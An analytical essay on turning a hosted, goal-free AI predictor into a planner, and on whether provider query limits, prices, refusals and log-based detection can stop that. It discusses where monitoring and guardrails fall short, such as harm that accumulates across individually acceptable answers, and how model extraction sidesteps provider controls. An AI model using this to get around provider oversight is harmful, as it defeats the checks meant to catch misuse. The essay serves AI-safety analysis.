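# Query limits, cost and detection as barriers to planning with a hosted AI predictor

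## How can a system that only predicts be used to plan?

A predictor is a system that takes a question about the world and returns a probability. Weather services and betting markets produce probabilities for narrow kinds of event, and an AI predictor could in principle produce them for almost any statement someone can write down. A hosted predictor is an AI predictor that runs on the servers of an organisation, called the provider, which can meter, refuse and record its use. The operator is the person or program that sends it questions over a network and acts on the answers, without ever holding a copy of the model.

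A predictor takes no actions itself, but an operator can use it to plan by asking how likely each available action is to bring about a desired result, then taking the action with the highest probability. Researchers have proposed predictors as a safer alternative to AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals on their own, so it matters how easily an operator can turn a predictor into the core of an agent. When a provider hosts the predictor, it also matters whether query limits, prices, delays or monitoring could hinder this.

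### One turn of the loop

Suppose an aid agency has to get water filters to a flooded district within twelve days. The logistics officer must make six decisions in order: the warehouse, the carrier, the port of entry, the customs procedure, the road inland, and the local group that handles the last few kilometres. Each decision has eight options. Planners call the number of steps the horizon, here six, and the number of options at each step the branching factor, here eight.

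The officer writes a short program, a planning loop, which does the following:

1. A proposer suggests candidate actions. Here it is a script that lists the eight warehouses, but the officer could do it by hand, or another AI model could.
2. The program turns each candidate into an action-conditional query, a question of the form "if the agency takes action A in situation S, how likely is outcome G?" S is a paragraph about the flood, the stock and the date, A is "ship from warehouse 3", and G is "the filters arrive by day twelve".
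3. The program compares the eight probabilities that come back and keeps the highest.
4. The agency acts on it, and a truck leaves the warehouse.
5. The program adds what happened to the description of the situation (the truck left half a day late, say) and starts again with the eight carriers.

The wording of step 2 can mislead. Agencies often pay for air freight only when a shipment is already behind schedule, so past air shipments may well have arrived late more often than others. An operator who asks how often air shipments arrive on time therefore gets a poor guide to what would happen if the agency chose air now. The operator needs to ask about an intervention, something the operator makes happen, which causal modellers write as do(A) instead of A. A predictor that has learned only which events tend to occur together would be a bad planning tool, however well calibrated it was on ordinary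 questions.

There is a further difficulty with asking about one step at a time. Suppose the answer for warehouse 3 is 0.62. The query fixed the warehouse and left the other five decisions open, so the 0.62 is an average over what agencies in that position tend to do next. Write a₁ for the first action, a₂ to a₆ for the rest, and Q(y | x) for the probability that the predictor gives to y in context x. Then, for an ideally consistent predictor,

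Q(G | S, a₁) = Σ Q(a₂…a₆ | S, a₁) × Q(G | S, a₁…a₆),

where the sum runs over all the ways of filling in the later steps. The officer doesn't want the average. The agency will choose the later steps too, and will choose them as well as it can, so the number that matters is the maximum of Q(G | S, a₁…a₆) over those later steps. The two can disagree. To make up some figures, warehouse 3 might average 0.62 with a best continuation of 0.70, while warehouse 5 averages 0.55 because most agencies pair it with a slow port, yet reaches 0.88 with the right one. Eight queries would send the officer to the wrong warehouse.

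A serious planning loop therefore queries the predictor about longer stretches of the plan before committing to anything. It can query complete six-step plans, or it can build a rollout, which is one simulated run of the plan. To build a rollout, the loop queries what the port is likely to look like on day four, adds one of the likely answers to the description of the situation, and continues as if it had happened. In both cases the loop repeats many times in simulation before any truck moves, which increases the number of queries.

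### Where the goal comes from

The operator supplies the goal by choosing G and by keeping the highest number in step 3, which is one line of code on the operator's machine. The predictor's answers don't favour arrival on time. If it gives 0.62 to arrival by day twelve, it gives 0.38 to arrival after that, and an operator who wanted the filters to be late could use the same eight answers and keep the lowest.

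This fits the account in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which divides agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. The paper defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. In the relief example, the predictor contributes much of the intelligence, while the officer's program and the relief agency's trucks contribute the remaining intelligence, the affordances and the goal-directedness.

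Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion themselves. A user could, "intentionally or inadvertently", build a system that repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers through outside software, and feeds new observations back in. Their version differs a little from the officer's loop, because the question "what would a skilled logistician do here?" also has the predictor propose the actions. That could save a lot of searching. Such open questions are a less natural fit for a system that returns only probabilities, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that one could in principle recover a language model's next-word predictions from the probabilities of suitably constructed statements. Anyone who can do that can have the predictor write out a plan one word at a time.

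This worry predates these papers. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling and using an "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues cite that work as a forerunner and point out that an oracle's answers still affect the world through the people who act on them.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors at LawZero, Mila and several universities have proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and forecasts without pursuing goals. The 2025 paper proposes pairing a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an "inference machine" that takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y. The 2026 paper defines the inference machine precisely and calls it the Predictor.

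The Predictor is a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The designers begin with a prior, a spread of belief over possible causal models of the world, which could, for example, favour models with short descriptions. They then condition the prior on a fixed dataset. The resulting probability is the right answer to each query in the sense that it follows from the prior and the data, though these may themselves be misleading. Before training, a processing stage labels most human text as a record that somebody said something. "The port authority announced on Monday that the pier was open" is entered as a fact about an announcement, and the Predictor assigns a separate probability to whether the pier was open, which would be useful to an officer planning a route.

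The training process also never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. They are explicit that it restricts how the Predictor is trained and not what the questions are about, so the designers may train it to answer queries about downstream consequences, including queries about interventions. The designers need this ability because their main safety device, the guardrail, works by asking the Predictor how likely a candidate action is to cause a specified harm. That is an action-conditional query with a harm in place of G. A predictor that can estimate how likely an action is to cause a disaster has what it needs to estimate how likely an action is to deliver water filters, so it's hard to see how a designer could remove the ability needed for planning without disabling the guardrail.

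Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give an example that shows how close the two uses are. An external program, known as a scaffold, holds the assigned goal and proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the vulnerability, create a new one or interrupt an essential service, and a deployment layer compares those estimates with preset safety thresholds before allowing the patch. The officer follows the same sequence of proposing, querying, comparing and acting, except that the officer's program looks for a maximum instead of checking each proposal against a threshold.

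The 2026 paper defines the Predictor as a function that assigns a number to each pair of context and statement and keeps no memory between evaluations, and the 2025 paper describes each call as a "fresh instance". This is meant to make it hard for a hidden agent inside the model to sustain a long-running scheme. It does little to hinder an operator, because the officer's program keeps the memory and includes the whole situation, with every step so far, in the context of each new query. The lack of memory does stop the Predictor from connecting the five-hundredth question in a search with the 499 before it, so only something outside the model could notice the pattern.

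The guardrail is one candidate. Before releasing an answer, the deployment layer has the Predictor estimate the probability of a designated harm H twice, once assuming the answer goes out and once assuming the user gets nothing. It converts both estimates to log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p)) and withholds the answer if the first exceeds the second by at least a threshold α. The queries about the filters would pass easily, as they should. But the rule applies to one release at a time, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect. They allow the guardrail's context to include a history of past queries and mention a cumulative risk budget as one option, but leave the design of such schemes to future work.

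The 2025 paper also acknowledges what its argument leaves out. Its central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss at initialisation, and the second is the factor by which training might enlarge that share. Nobody can compute either quantity directly at present, as the paper concedes. Even if both were tiny, the theorem would cover only danger that originates in the Predictor. The abstract notes that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and the section on scope excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the Predictor. The paper leaves misuse to guardrails, security measures around the system, and law and regulation.

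I think this is still an improvement on an ordinary AI agent when the developer writes the scaffold, because the agency sits in explicit code that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues require every selection the scaffold makes outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. A hosted predictor with outside customers lacks this advantage, because the officer's program runs on the officer's computer, where the provider cannot audit it.

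 That difference in who holds the code is the crux for everything a provider might try.

The 2025 paper argues that enough computation drives towards zero the share of queries on which the Predictor is confident but the ideal posterior is not. Rare exceptions can remain at any finite amount of training, and a planning loop is a good way of finding them. It asks about many candidates and keeps the one that scores highest, which may be a good plan or one the Predictor is wrong about. The paper calls the second kind "false treasures", because they exist only in the model. An officer who searches through more candidates therefore needs to check the winning plan more carefully, perhaps by rewording the question or asking about each leg separately, and those checks also use up queries.

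The 2026 paper describes a design, with requirements and proofs but no trained system to test. It specifies what the labelling of the training text must achieve, but not how to do it. The planning loop doesn't depend on the design succeeding, because it can use any hosted model that returns usable forecasts, including a general-purpose language model that answers "about 60%".

### What hosting changes

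If the provider published the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the officer could run the loop on the agency's own machines for as long as the hardware and electricity budget allowed, and nobody else would see the queries. With a hosted predictor, every query in step 2 goes through the provider, which can interfere in several ways.

The provider can limit the predictor's answers. A rate limit caps the number of requests, or the amount of text, per minute or per day. A query budget caps the total number, cost or cumulative risk of the answers a user may receive. If the budget is small enough, the officer can compare warehouses but can't explore what would follow from choosing each one, and has to go back to choosing based on averages.

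The provider can charge for each answer, so checking another candidate has to be worth more to the agency than the price of one answer. The provider can also answer slowly. This delays a step-by-step search more than a set of separate queries, because the agency can send all eight warehouse queries at once but can't ask about the port until it has the answer about the warehouse. Finally, the provider can refuse to answer, which leaves the agency without a number for one of the options it is comparing.

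Finally, the host can use stateful detection, which means keeping a log and judging each query together with earlier ones from the same user or group. The model itself is stateless and keeps no such record. In the officer's case, the log would show eight questions identical except for the name of a warehouse, then a batch that all mention warehouse 5 and differ only in the carrier, with "arrive by day twelve" in every one. It would not show the agency comparing the answers or sending the trucks. An insurer pricing the risk of late deliveries might send much the same questions without shipping anything.

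Providers' closest experience of reading logs for this kind of purpose comes from model extraction, which means copying a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When the target is a language model, this is called distillation. Extraction also matters directly for planning, because an operator with a good enough copy could run the planning loop on their own hardware, where the provider's caps, prices and logs would not apply.

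## How many queries does planning need in theory?

Caps, prices and delays all make queries scarce, so how much they hinder the relief agency's officer depends on how many queries a planning loop needs. Planning six decisions with eight options each can take anywhere from 48 queries to billions, depending mostly on how far ahead the loop searches and whether the hosted model returns a probability or only one example of what might happen.

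### Counting plans on the running example

The most thorough method is to query the predictor about every complete plan. With six decisions (warehouse, carrier, port and so on) and eight options for each, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 plans, and each needs one action-conditional query. The officer would want to repeat the search after each step, since a truck may break down or a port may close. This raises the total only to 299,592 queries, because fewer decisions remain each time. Each decision added to the horizon multiplies the number of plans by eight, so twelve decisions would take about 69 billion queries even without replanning.

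Breaking the choices into smaller ones doesn't reduce the number of combinations. The officer could pick each warehouse through three yes-or-no choices, but six choices among eight would then become eighteen choices between two, which still gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations.

One-step lookahead, the officer's original loop, needs far fewer queries, 8 × 6 = 48. It chose the wrong warehouse because its answers were averages over the later steps. This averaging does no harm if delivery requires every leg to succeed, the chance of success on each leg depends only on the option chosen there, and agencies' later choices don't depend on their earlier ones. A whole plan's probability of success is then a product, p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆. Averaging over the later legs multiplies the figure for every warehouse by the same constant, so the warehouse with the highest average is also the best one. One-step lookahead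 fails when choices interact, for example when warehouse 5 is excellent with one port and poor with the other seven.

The officer could try to avoid the average by asking, "If the agency ships from warehouse 5 and then makes the best possible choice at every later step, how likely are the filters to arrive by day twelve?" Planning theorists call the correct answer the optimal action-value, and 48 correct answers would be enough to plan perfectly. But this question moves the search over 8⁵ = 32,768 continuations into the predictor. An accurate answer isn't guaranteed, because the training data mostly record what agencies did rather than the best they could have done. The exponential counts stop mattering to the extent that the predictor can answer such questions well.

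### Sparse sampling

Planning theory mostly starts from a generative model, or simulator, which is a weaker tool than a predictor that returns probabilities. It takes a situation and an action and returns one randomly drawn next situation. Two identical queries about shipping through port 2 might return "the ship docks on day five" and "a strike closes the port".

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how many queries planning needs with such a simulator. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next situation, or state, depends only on the present state and the action, and each step may give a reward. In the relief case the reward is 1 if the filters arrive by day twelve and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability that they arrive in time.

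Their algorithm builds a tree of possible futures. From the present state it tries each action C times, which gives C sampled next states per action. It does the same from each of those states, and so on down to a depth of H steps. Then it works back up with the rule

V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ × (1/C) × Σ V̂ₕ₋₁(s′ᵢ) ],

where R is the reward, the sum runs over the C sampled next states, V̂₀ is zero, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less (the officer can set it to 1, since the plan has a fixed length). The rule averages over what chance might do and maximises over what the agency might do. It therefore values warehouse 5 by its best continuation, and lets the later choices respond to events, which a plan fixed in advance cannot do.

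With k actions, C samples per action and H steps, the tree has about (kC)ᴴ branches at the bottom. For example, eight actions with five samples each make 40 branches per step, so six steps make 40⁶, or about 4.1 billion.

The number of possible states doesn't affect that count. The port on day four might be in any of a million conditions, but the loop needs only the average value over them, not the probability of each. The error of an average over C random draws depends on C and on how widely the values spread. Kearns and colleagues show that the chance of the estimate being off by more than λ is at most e^(−λ²C/V²), where V is the largest possible value, whether the world has ten states or infinitely many. A longer horizon takes many more queries because estimating the value of each sampled state requires 40 more branches, each of which needs 40 more.

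Five samples is also far fewer than Kearns and colleagues need for their guarantee. For a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 per step and a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, their formulas give a depth of 79 and about 58 billion samples per action at every node.

They suggest several savings that matter more in practice. The loop can sample less at deeper levels and merge branches that reach the same state. If every action has only one possible result, the tree shrinks to kᴴ, the 262,144 from before. The loop can also stop early and use an estimate instead of zero at the bottom of the tree. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) takes merging further by replacing the separate subtrees with layers of sampled states that all branches share.

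Stopping early suits a predictor particularly well. For each warehouse, the officer's program could sample five ways the first few days might go, which takes 40 queries. For each of those 40 situations, it could then request the probability of arrival under each of the eight carriers, which takes another 320. It would keep the best carrier in each situation, average over the five situations for each warehouse and compare the warehouses. This two-step search takes 360 queries in total. Its weakness is that the arrival probabilities still average over the usual choices of port, customs and road.

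### What the bounds assume

Another line of theory accepts a dependence on the number of states in return for a mild dependence on the horizon. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied a planner that samples every pair of state and action equally often, builds a table of estimated transition probabilities and plans on the table. They showed that

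T = c × N × β³ / ε² × ln(c₀N / δ)

samples are enough to estimate the optimal action-value of every pair to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. N is the number of state-action pairs, and β = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. Their constants are c = 68 and c₀ = 12. The result assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that the planner can start from any state.

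Doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by eight, but it squares the sparse-sampling count, from 4.1 billion to about 10¹⁹. To apply the bound, the officer must first reduce the problem to a short list of states. If only the step, the last option chosen and the day matter, there are at most 6 × 8 × 12 = 576 states, or 4,608 pairs of state and option. With β = 6 and both ε and δ at 0.05, the formula gives about 377 billion samples. The figure is this large mostly because the proof covers the worst case for all the pairs at once.

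A predictor that returns probabilities would do much better in the same small world. For each pair, the officer could query how likely the next leg is to end on each of the twelve days, then solve the resulting table on a laptop. This would take at most 55,296 queries, but only if the assumption about what matters holds. If customs papers depend on the warehouse, the state has to include the warehouse from then on. Ten additional yes-or-no facts would multiply the number of states by 1,024.

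Azar and colleagues also claimed a lower bound of the same form, which would mean that no method could do essentially better. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the group's 2013 proof. They prove a replacement bound for planners that fix the number of samples for each pair in advance, so it doesn't cover a planning loop, which chooses each query after seeing earlier answers. They list a 2020 bound by Feng and colleagues that does cover planning loops, with the same dependence on the number of pairs, the horizon and ε, and a slightly weaker logarithmic factor.

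The officer needs a good action only for today's situation. Kearns and colleagues prove that even for this easier task, the exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable if the planner has only a simulator. Their proof uses a tree with two branches per step and a reward at a single leaf. The other leaves have no reward and give no clue to its location, so a planner has to try on the order of 2ᴴ paths to find it. With eight options at each of six steps, the equivalent case would be one in which exactly one of the 262,144 plans delivers the filters.

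Most real problems do have clues, and theorists have asked how much these help. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, studied a strong clue. For every state and action, the planner knows d measurements, such as distance, customs backlog and the carrier's record, and is guaranteed that the optimal action-value is a weighted sum of them with d unknown weights. They proved that any planner that always comes within about 0.07 of the best achievable value needs at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2ᴴ)) queries in the worst case, which is exponential in either the number of measurements d or the horizon H.

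The proof relies on a set of actions whose size is exponential in d and on random rewards at the last step. At that step, the one good action differs from the others by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the horizon, so the randomness in the rewards hides the difference.

Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, then showed that planning can be hard with far fewer actions, a number that grows only as the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2). For a fixed number of actions A, they give a polynomial method in several of the settings they study, but the polynomial contains the term (dH/δ)ᴬ, where δ is now the permitted loss. For ten measurements, six steps, a loss of 0.1 and eight options, that term alone is 600⁸, about 10²².

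A provider can't rely on these results for protection. They show that no planner can solve some planning problems with a modest number of queries, but those problems were constructed for the proofs. In relief work, by contrast, a planner can learn a good deal about every plan that uses a port from a shipment stuck there on day nine.

### One sampled outcome against one probability

The lower bounds also assume a simulator, and a predictor that returns a probability gives much more information per query. Suppose the officer has a single complete plan and wants its chance of success from a simulator. The natural method is to run the plan n times and count the successes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share p̂ can stray from the true chance p:

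P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so the officer needs 738 rollouts. If the simulator advances one decision per query, each rollout takes six queries and the plan takes 4,428. Halving the margin quadruples the number of rollouts and the total number of queries.

Repeating these rollouts across a search raises the totals far above the earlier counts. One-step lookahead needs 35,424 rollouts instead of 48 queries. Scoring all 262,144 plans takes about 193 million rollouts, and 5% of the estimates could still fall outside the margin. For 95% confidence that every estimate is within the margin, each plan needs 3,234 rollouts, or about 848 million in total.

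A calibrated predictor gives its estimate in one answer. Calibrated means, for example, that about 70% of the events to which it gives 70% happen. Planning also requires a predictor that separates good plans from bad ones. If 60% of shipments arrived on time, a predictor that gave every plan 0.6 would be calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Repeating a query reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the predictor's own mistakes. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would return the same number every time if it were sent the same query 738 times.

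Some of the hardness results also no longer hold if the predictor gives exact probabilities. In the 2020 construction by Weisz and colleagues, only the final rewards are random, and a predictor that returned the exact expected reward would remove that randomness. Weisz and colleagues note that a polynomial number of queries is enough in worlds with no randomness, however many actions there are. Exact probabilities make the hidden-leaf problem easier too. If agencies usually chose at random among later options, the warehouse on the single good path would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of success and the other seven would have none. Eight exact answers would identify that warehouse, but errors of even 0.001 would hide the difference.

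The advantage applies only to operators who can get a number from the model. A language model that instead writes a story about how the shipment went is acting as a simulator. Many hosted models can do either, and the officer would choose the number.

### What a good proposer changes

All the counts so far come from treating the options as a list to work through. A person with experience of floods wouldn't consider most of the 262,144 plans, and a capable language model wouldn't propose most of them either.

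Suppose that each suggestion from the proposer is adequate with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n suggestions all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to δ, the loop needs

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

suggestions. For p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 this is 58.4, so 59 suggestions contain at least one adequate plan with 95% probability. The predictor scores each with one query. A better proposer with p = 0.2 needs 14, and a poor one with p = 0.001 needs 2,995. A proposer that picks blindly when only one plan in 262,144 would do needs about 785,000, three times as many as working through the list, because blind picks repeat themselves.

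Neither the horizon nor the branching factor appears in the formula, but p depends on the horizon. If the proposer gets each decision right 60% of the time, it gets all six right with probability 0.6⁶, about 0.047, and the loop needs 63 suggestions. For twelve decisions, it needs 1,375. The growth is still exponential, but each additional step multiplies the count by about 1.7 instead of 8. A proposer that is right 90% of the time per step needs only 4 suggestions for six steps and 10 for twelve.

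The formula assumes that the suggestions are independent, which is doubtful. A language model that misunderstands customs rules will propose fifty plans with the same mistake. The formula then underestimates how many suggestions are needed, and the officer would do better to get suggestions from different sources than to request more from one model.

Learning theory supports the general point that narrowing the search matters more than the size of the world. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) considers a planner that only has to match the best strategy in a given class. The number of simulator samples it needs depends on the class's spanning capacity, which is how many different state-action pairs its strategies can reach together. A shortlist of 59 fixed plans has a spanning capacity of at most 59, however many plans are possible. The officer could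 estimate all 59 to within 0.05 with about 92,000 simulator rollouts, or with 59 queries to a predictor.

The proposer therefore reduces the number of queries more than anything else, and a provider cannot control a proposer that runs on the officer's own machine.

### Why more search brings less and less

Choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans that the predictor has overestimated, and the largest overestimate grows as the loop compares more plans. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

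Suppose the candidate plans' true chances of success are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose also that the predictor's errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that each error is independent of the rest. The table shows the winning plan's average score and its average true chance of success.

| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true chance | Best choice with a perfect predictor |
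| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 59 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 262,144 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

In every row, half of the winning plan's apparent advantage over the average plan is not real. More search still helps, but going from 59 queries to 262,144 adds only eight percentage points. An officer who pays for each answer would probably stop long before that, and would still need to read a predicted 0.92 as about 0.76.

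Errors that follow a bell curve are a favorable case. Suppose instead that one plan in a thousand is badly overrated, with a score of 0.99 and a true chance of success of 0.30. A shortlist of 59 plans has about a 6% chance of containing one. The complete list would contain about 262, and the loop would almost always pick one of them. The full search would then deliver the filters half as often as choosing a plan at random. An operator therefore has a reason to keep the search small even if the provider does nothing to restrict queries.

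Experiments with learned simulators, which researchers call world models, show a related limit on the horizon. Each simulated step starts from the previous step's output, so errors accumulate. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the horizon with the state, so that the planner looks less far ahead where the model's accumulated error is large. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, results fell by 8.8% to 85.8% on three of the four tasks, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation as at the standard setting.

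An operator can avoid some of this accumulation by querying the predictor directly about arrival on day twelve instead of simulating the days between. Good short-range forecasts are weak evidence that the direct answer is accurate, though. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports an independent reproduction of a world model called LeWorldModel on a navigation task. Of its three versions, the one with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst at long-horizon planning. The study can't isolate the cause because it had only three versions, which also differed in how much context the model received.

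Jiang and colleagues found in 2015 that a planner with an inaccurate model does best with a shortened horizon. *POMRL* (2022) builds on this result and finds that the best horizon lengthens as the model learns from more data. The number of queries worth sending to a hosted predictor is therefore likely to rise as the provider improves the predictor.

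## How many queries have working planners used?

According to the formulas, the officer's loop takes 48 queries if it looks one step ahead, 262,144 if it scores every plan, and around 60 if a good proposer supplies the plans. Researchers have built planners of each type, and the published counts range from one pass of questions to 54,000 simulated plans per task. Recent planners that use a large language model to propose plans are near the bottom of that range, and most simulate fewer than a hundred plans.

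Query counts are hard to compare across papers because authors count different things. A six-step rollout can take six predictions or one, depending on the predictor. Some papers report only the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and several don't report how often the planner queried its model.

### Board games and the first language-model planners

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the moves that have looked good so far. Each simulation follows the tree from the current position to one the search has not yet examined. A neural network then estimates who will win from there and gives a probability for each legal move, and the search passes the estimate back up the tree. Each simulation therefore uses roughly one query, and the move probabilities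 act as a built-in proposer of moves to search. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training (Silver et al., 2018, *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play*).

Search greatly improved play even with a strong network. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated most probable. A 400-point Elo gap corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one.

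AlphaZero searched with the true rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) describes MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, a situation closer to the officer's. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Its median Atari score was 2,041% of a human player's, against 1,921% for R2D2, a strong system that doesn't plan. In Ms. Pac-Man it still learned to play well with six or seven simulations per move, too few to try each of the eight available actions once. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) changed how the search chooses which moves to examine, and the new version could learn Go with as few as two simulations per move.

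These small query counts were possible because the networks had trained on millions of plays of the same game. There have not been millions of flood relief operations to train on, so a planner for the officer's problem needs another way to choose which options to try.

In *Reasoning with Language Model Is Planning with World Model*, Hao and colleagues (2023) used a single open model, LLaMA-33B, both to propose actions and to predict the situation that would follow each one, and ran a tree search over its answers. They tested this method, RAP, on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about restacking blocks. RAP solved 26% of the puzzles that needed six moves with ten simulations per puzzle, and 42% with twenty. The same model solved none of them when it reasoned step by step without a search. Each simulation takes several calls to the model, since each new step needs suggested actions, a predicted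 state and a score.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu et al., 2024) applied the idea to websites with a planner called WebDreamer. GPT-4o suggested a few possible clicks, described what each would do to the page, and chose the most promising. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, WebDreamer completed about 24% of tasks, compared with about 18% when GPT-4o acted without simulating. A planner that actually clicked through the site and backed out of dead ends completed about 26%. A relief agency can't use that method, because it can't send a truck to see what happens and then undo the decision.

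*Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) applies RAP's kind of search to tool selection, where a language model has to pick the right program from a huge catalogue. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict a tool's reply, how useful that reply would be, the risk that the call would fail and the delay. The planner runs 30 rollouts per user request, and each can involve three model calls (to rank the candidates, fill in the tool's inputs and predict the outcome), for a total of up to about 90. On 1,000 test requests, the planner succeeded 78.5% of the time. When the search assumed that every tool call would work instead of predicting whether it would, success fell to 61.5% and the share of failed tool calls rose from 4.1% to 28.3%.

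The comparison with the 61.5% is weaker evidence for simulating than it looks, because that figure comes from a search running on a false assumption. ToolGen, a competing system that picks tools without simulating them, is a better comparison. Across the full benchmark, Lookahead-R completed 77.4% of tasks and ToolGen completed 75.8%.

### LaLa-World and the cost of a blind proposer

The clearest measurement of what a good proposer saves comes from robotics. In *LaLa-World*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts how a scene will change after an action described in words. Given a starting image and a goal image, the model can score a sequence of actions by how far the predicted result is from the goal, so lower scores are better.

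The standard way to plan with such a model is the cross-entropy method, an optimiser that uses no task-specific knowledge. It draws action sequences at random, keeps those with the best scores, shifts its sampling towards them and repeats. In the LaLa-World experiments, it used 4,500 to 54,000 rollouts per attempt at a task.

Song and colleagues then replaced the optimiser with a language model, either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. It receives the two images and writes a batch of candidate plans in phrases like "move 0.6 left and 1.7 down". LaLa-World returns one score per plan, and the language model uses the scores to write a better batch. After a few rounds, the robot carries out the best-scoring plan. The language model never receives the predicted scenes, so it learns about the predictor only through the scores, as the officer's program does. In the largest setting, it wrote 30 candidates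 in each of three rounds, so choosing a single plan took 90 rollouts.

The table gives success rates, with the number of rollouts per attempt in brackets. For DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings, it gives a score for the planned actions instead.

| Task | Cross-entropy method | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall (steer around a wall) | 95.8% (9,000) | 100.0% (90) | 91.3% (8) |
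| PointMaze (steer through a maze) | 56.2% (9,000) | 31.2% (90) | 26.1% (24) |
| RoboCasa Reach (move a robot arm to a target) | 40.6% (54,000) | 53.1% (80) | 17.4% (96) |
| DROID (action score) | 40.2 (4,500) | 36.2 (40) | 44.7 (48) |

The language models used about a hundredth as many rollouts as the optimiser, and in some cases less than a five-hundredth. Opus 5 did better than the optimiser on two of the four tasks and Astra on one, but both did much worse on PointMaze. Song and colleagues identify tasks that need precise control as the remaining weakness, which makes sense if the language model is guessing numbers that the optimiser can refine by trial and error.

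Some of the differences amount to only a few successes. The optimiser's 40.6% success rate on RoboCasa and its reported standard error of 8.7 points are consistent with 32 trials, so Opus 5's lead there would be 17 successes to 13. Astra's three success rates are all consistent with just 23 trials. The gap on PointMaze is too large to be explained by a small number of trials.

A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't include the cross-entropy method with only 90 rollouts. That method may not have needed most of its 9,000 rollouts, in which case less of the saving is due to the language model. The two language models also had different budgets, so the table is a poor guide to which plans better.

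The number of queries to a hosted predictor depends on whether each query covers one step or a whole plan. LaLa-World simulates a plan step by step, over at most six steps, so 90 rollouts take up to 540 predictions. The same search would take 90 queries if the predictor returned the probability of success for a complete plan. That is close to the 59 suggestions that the theory gives for a proposer whose plans are adequate one time in twenty, although the 90 plans aren't independent guesses because the search uses rounds of feedback.

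The officer's problem may also suit a language model better than PointMaze does, because choosing from a list of eight ports requires general knowledge about ports and doesn't involve specifying an exact force.

### When simulation did not help

Several recent studies added a predictive model to a working agent and found little benefit, or harm. Their explanations differ, and the differences affect whether the result would apply to the officer.

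In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), Ganapavarapu and Patel tested agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. Their baseline agent calls a tool, reads the real reply and decides what to do next. The other agents first write a complete plan, using a second model to predict what each tool would return, and then execute the plan. The test had 24 tasks, each needing tools from two or three servers.

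With gpt-oss-120b, a mid-sized open model, as the planner, simulation raised the overall score from 36.1% to as much as 44.8%. Almost all of the gain came from choosing better tools, and task completion rose only from 41.7% to 41.9% for the best simulating agent. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, the baseline scored 56.6% and the simulating agents scored between 36.0% and 52.1%.

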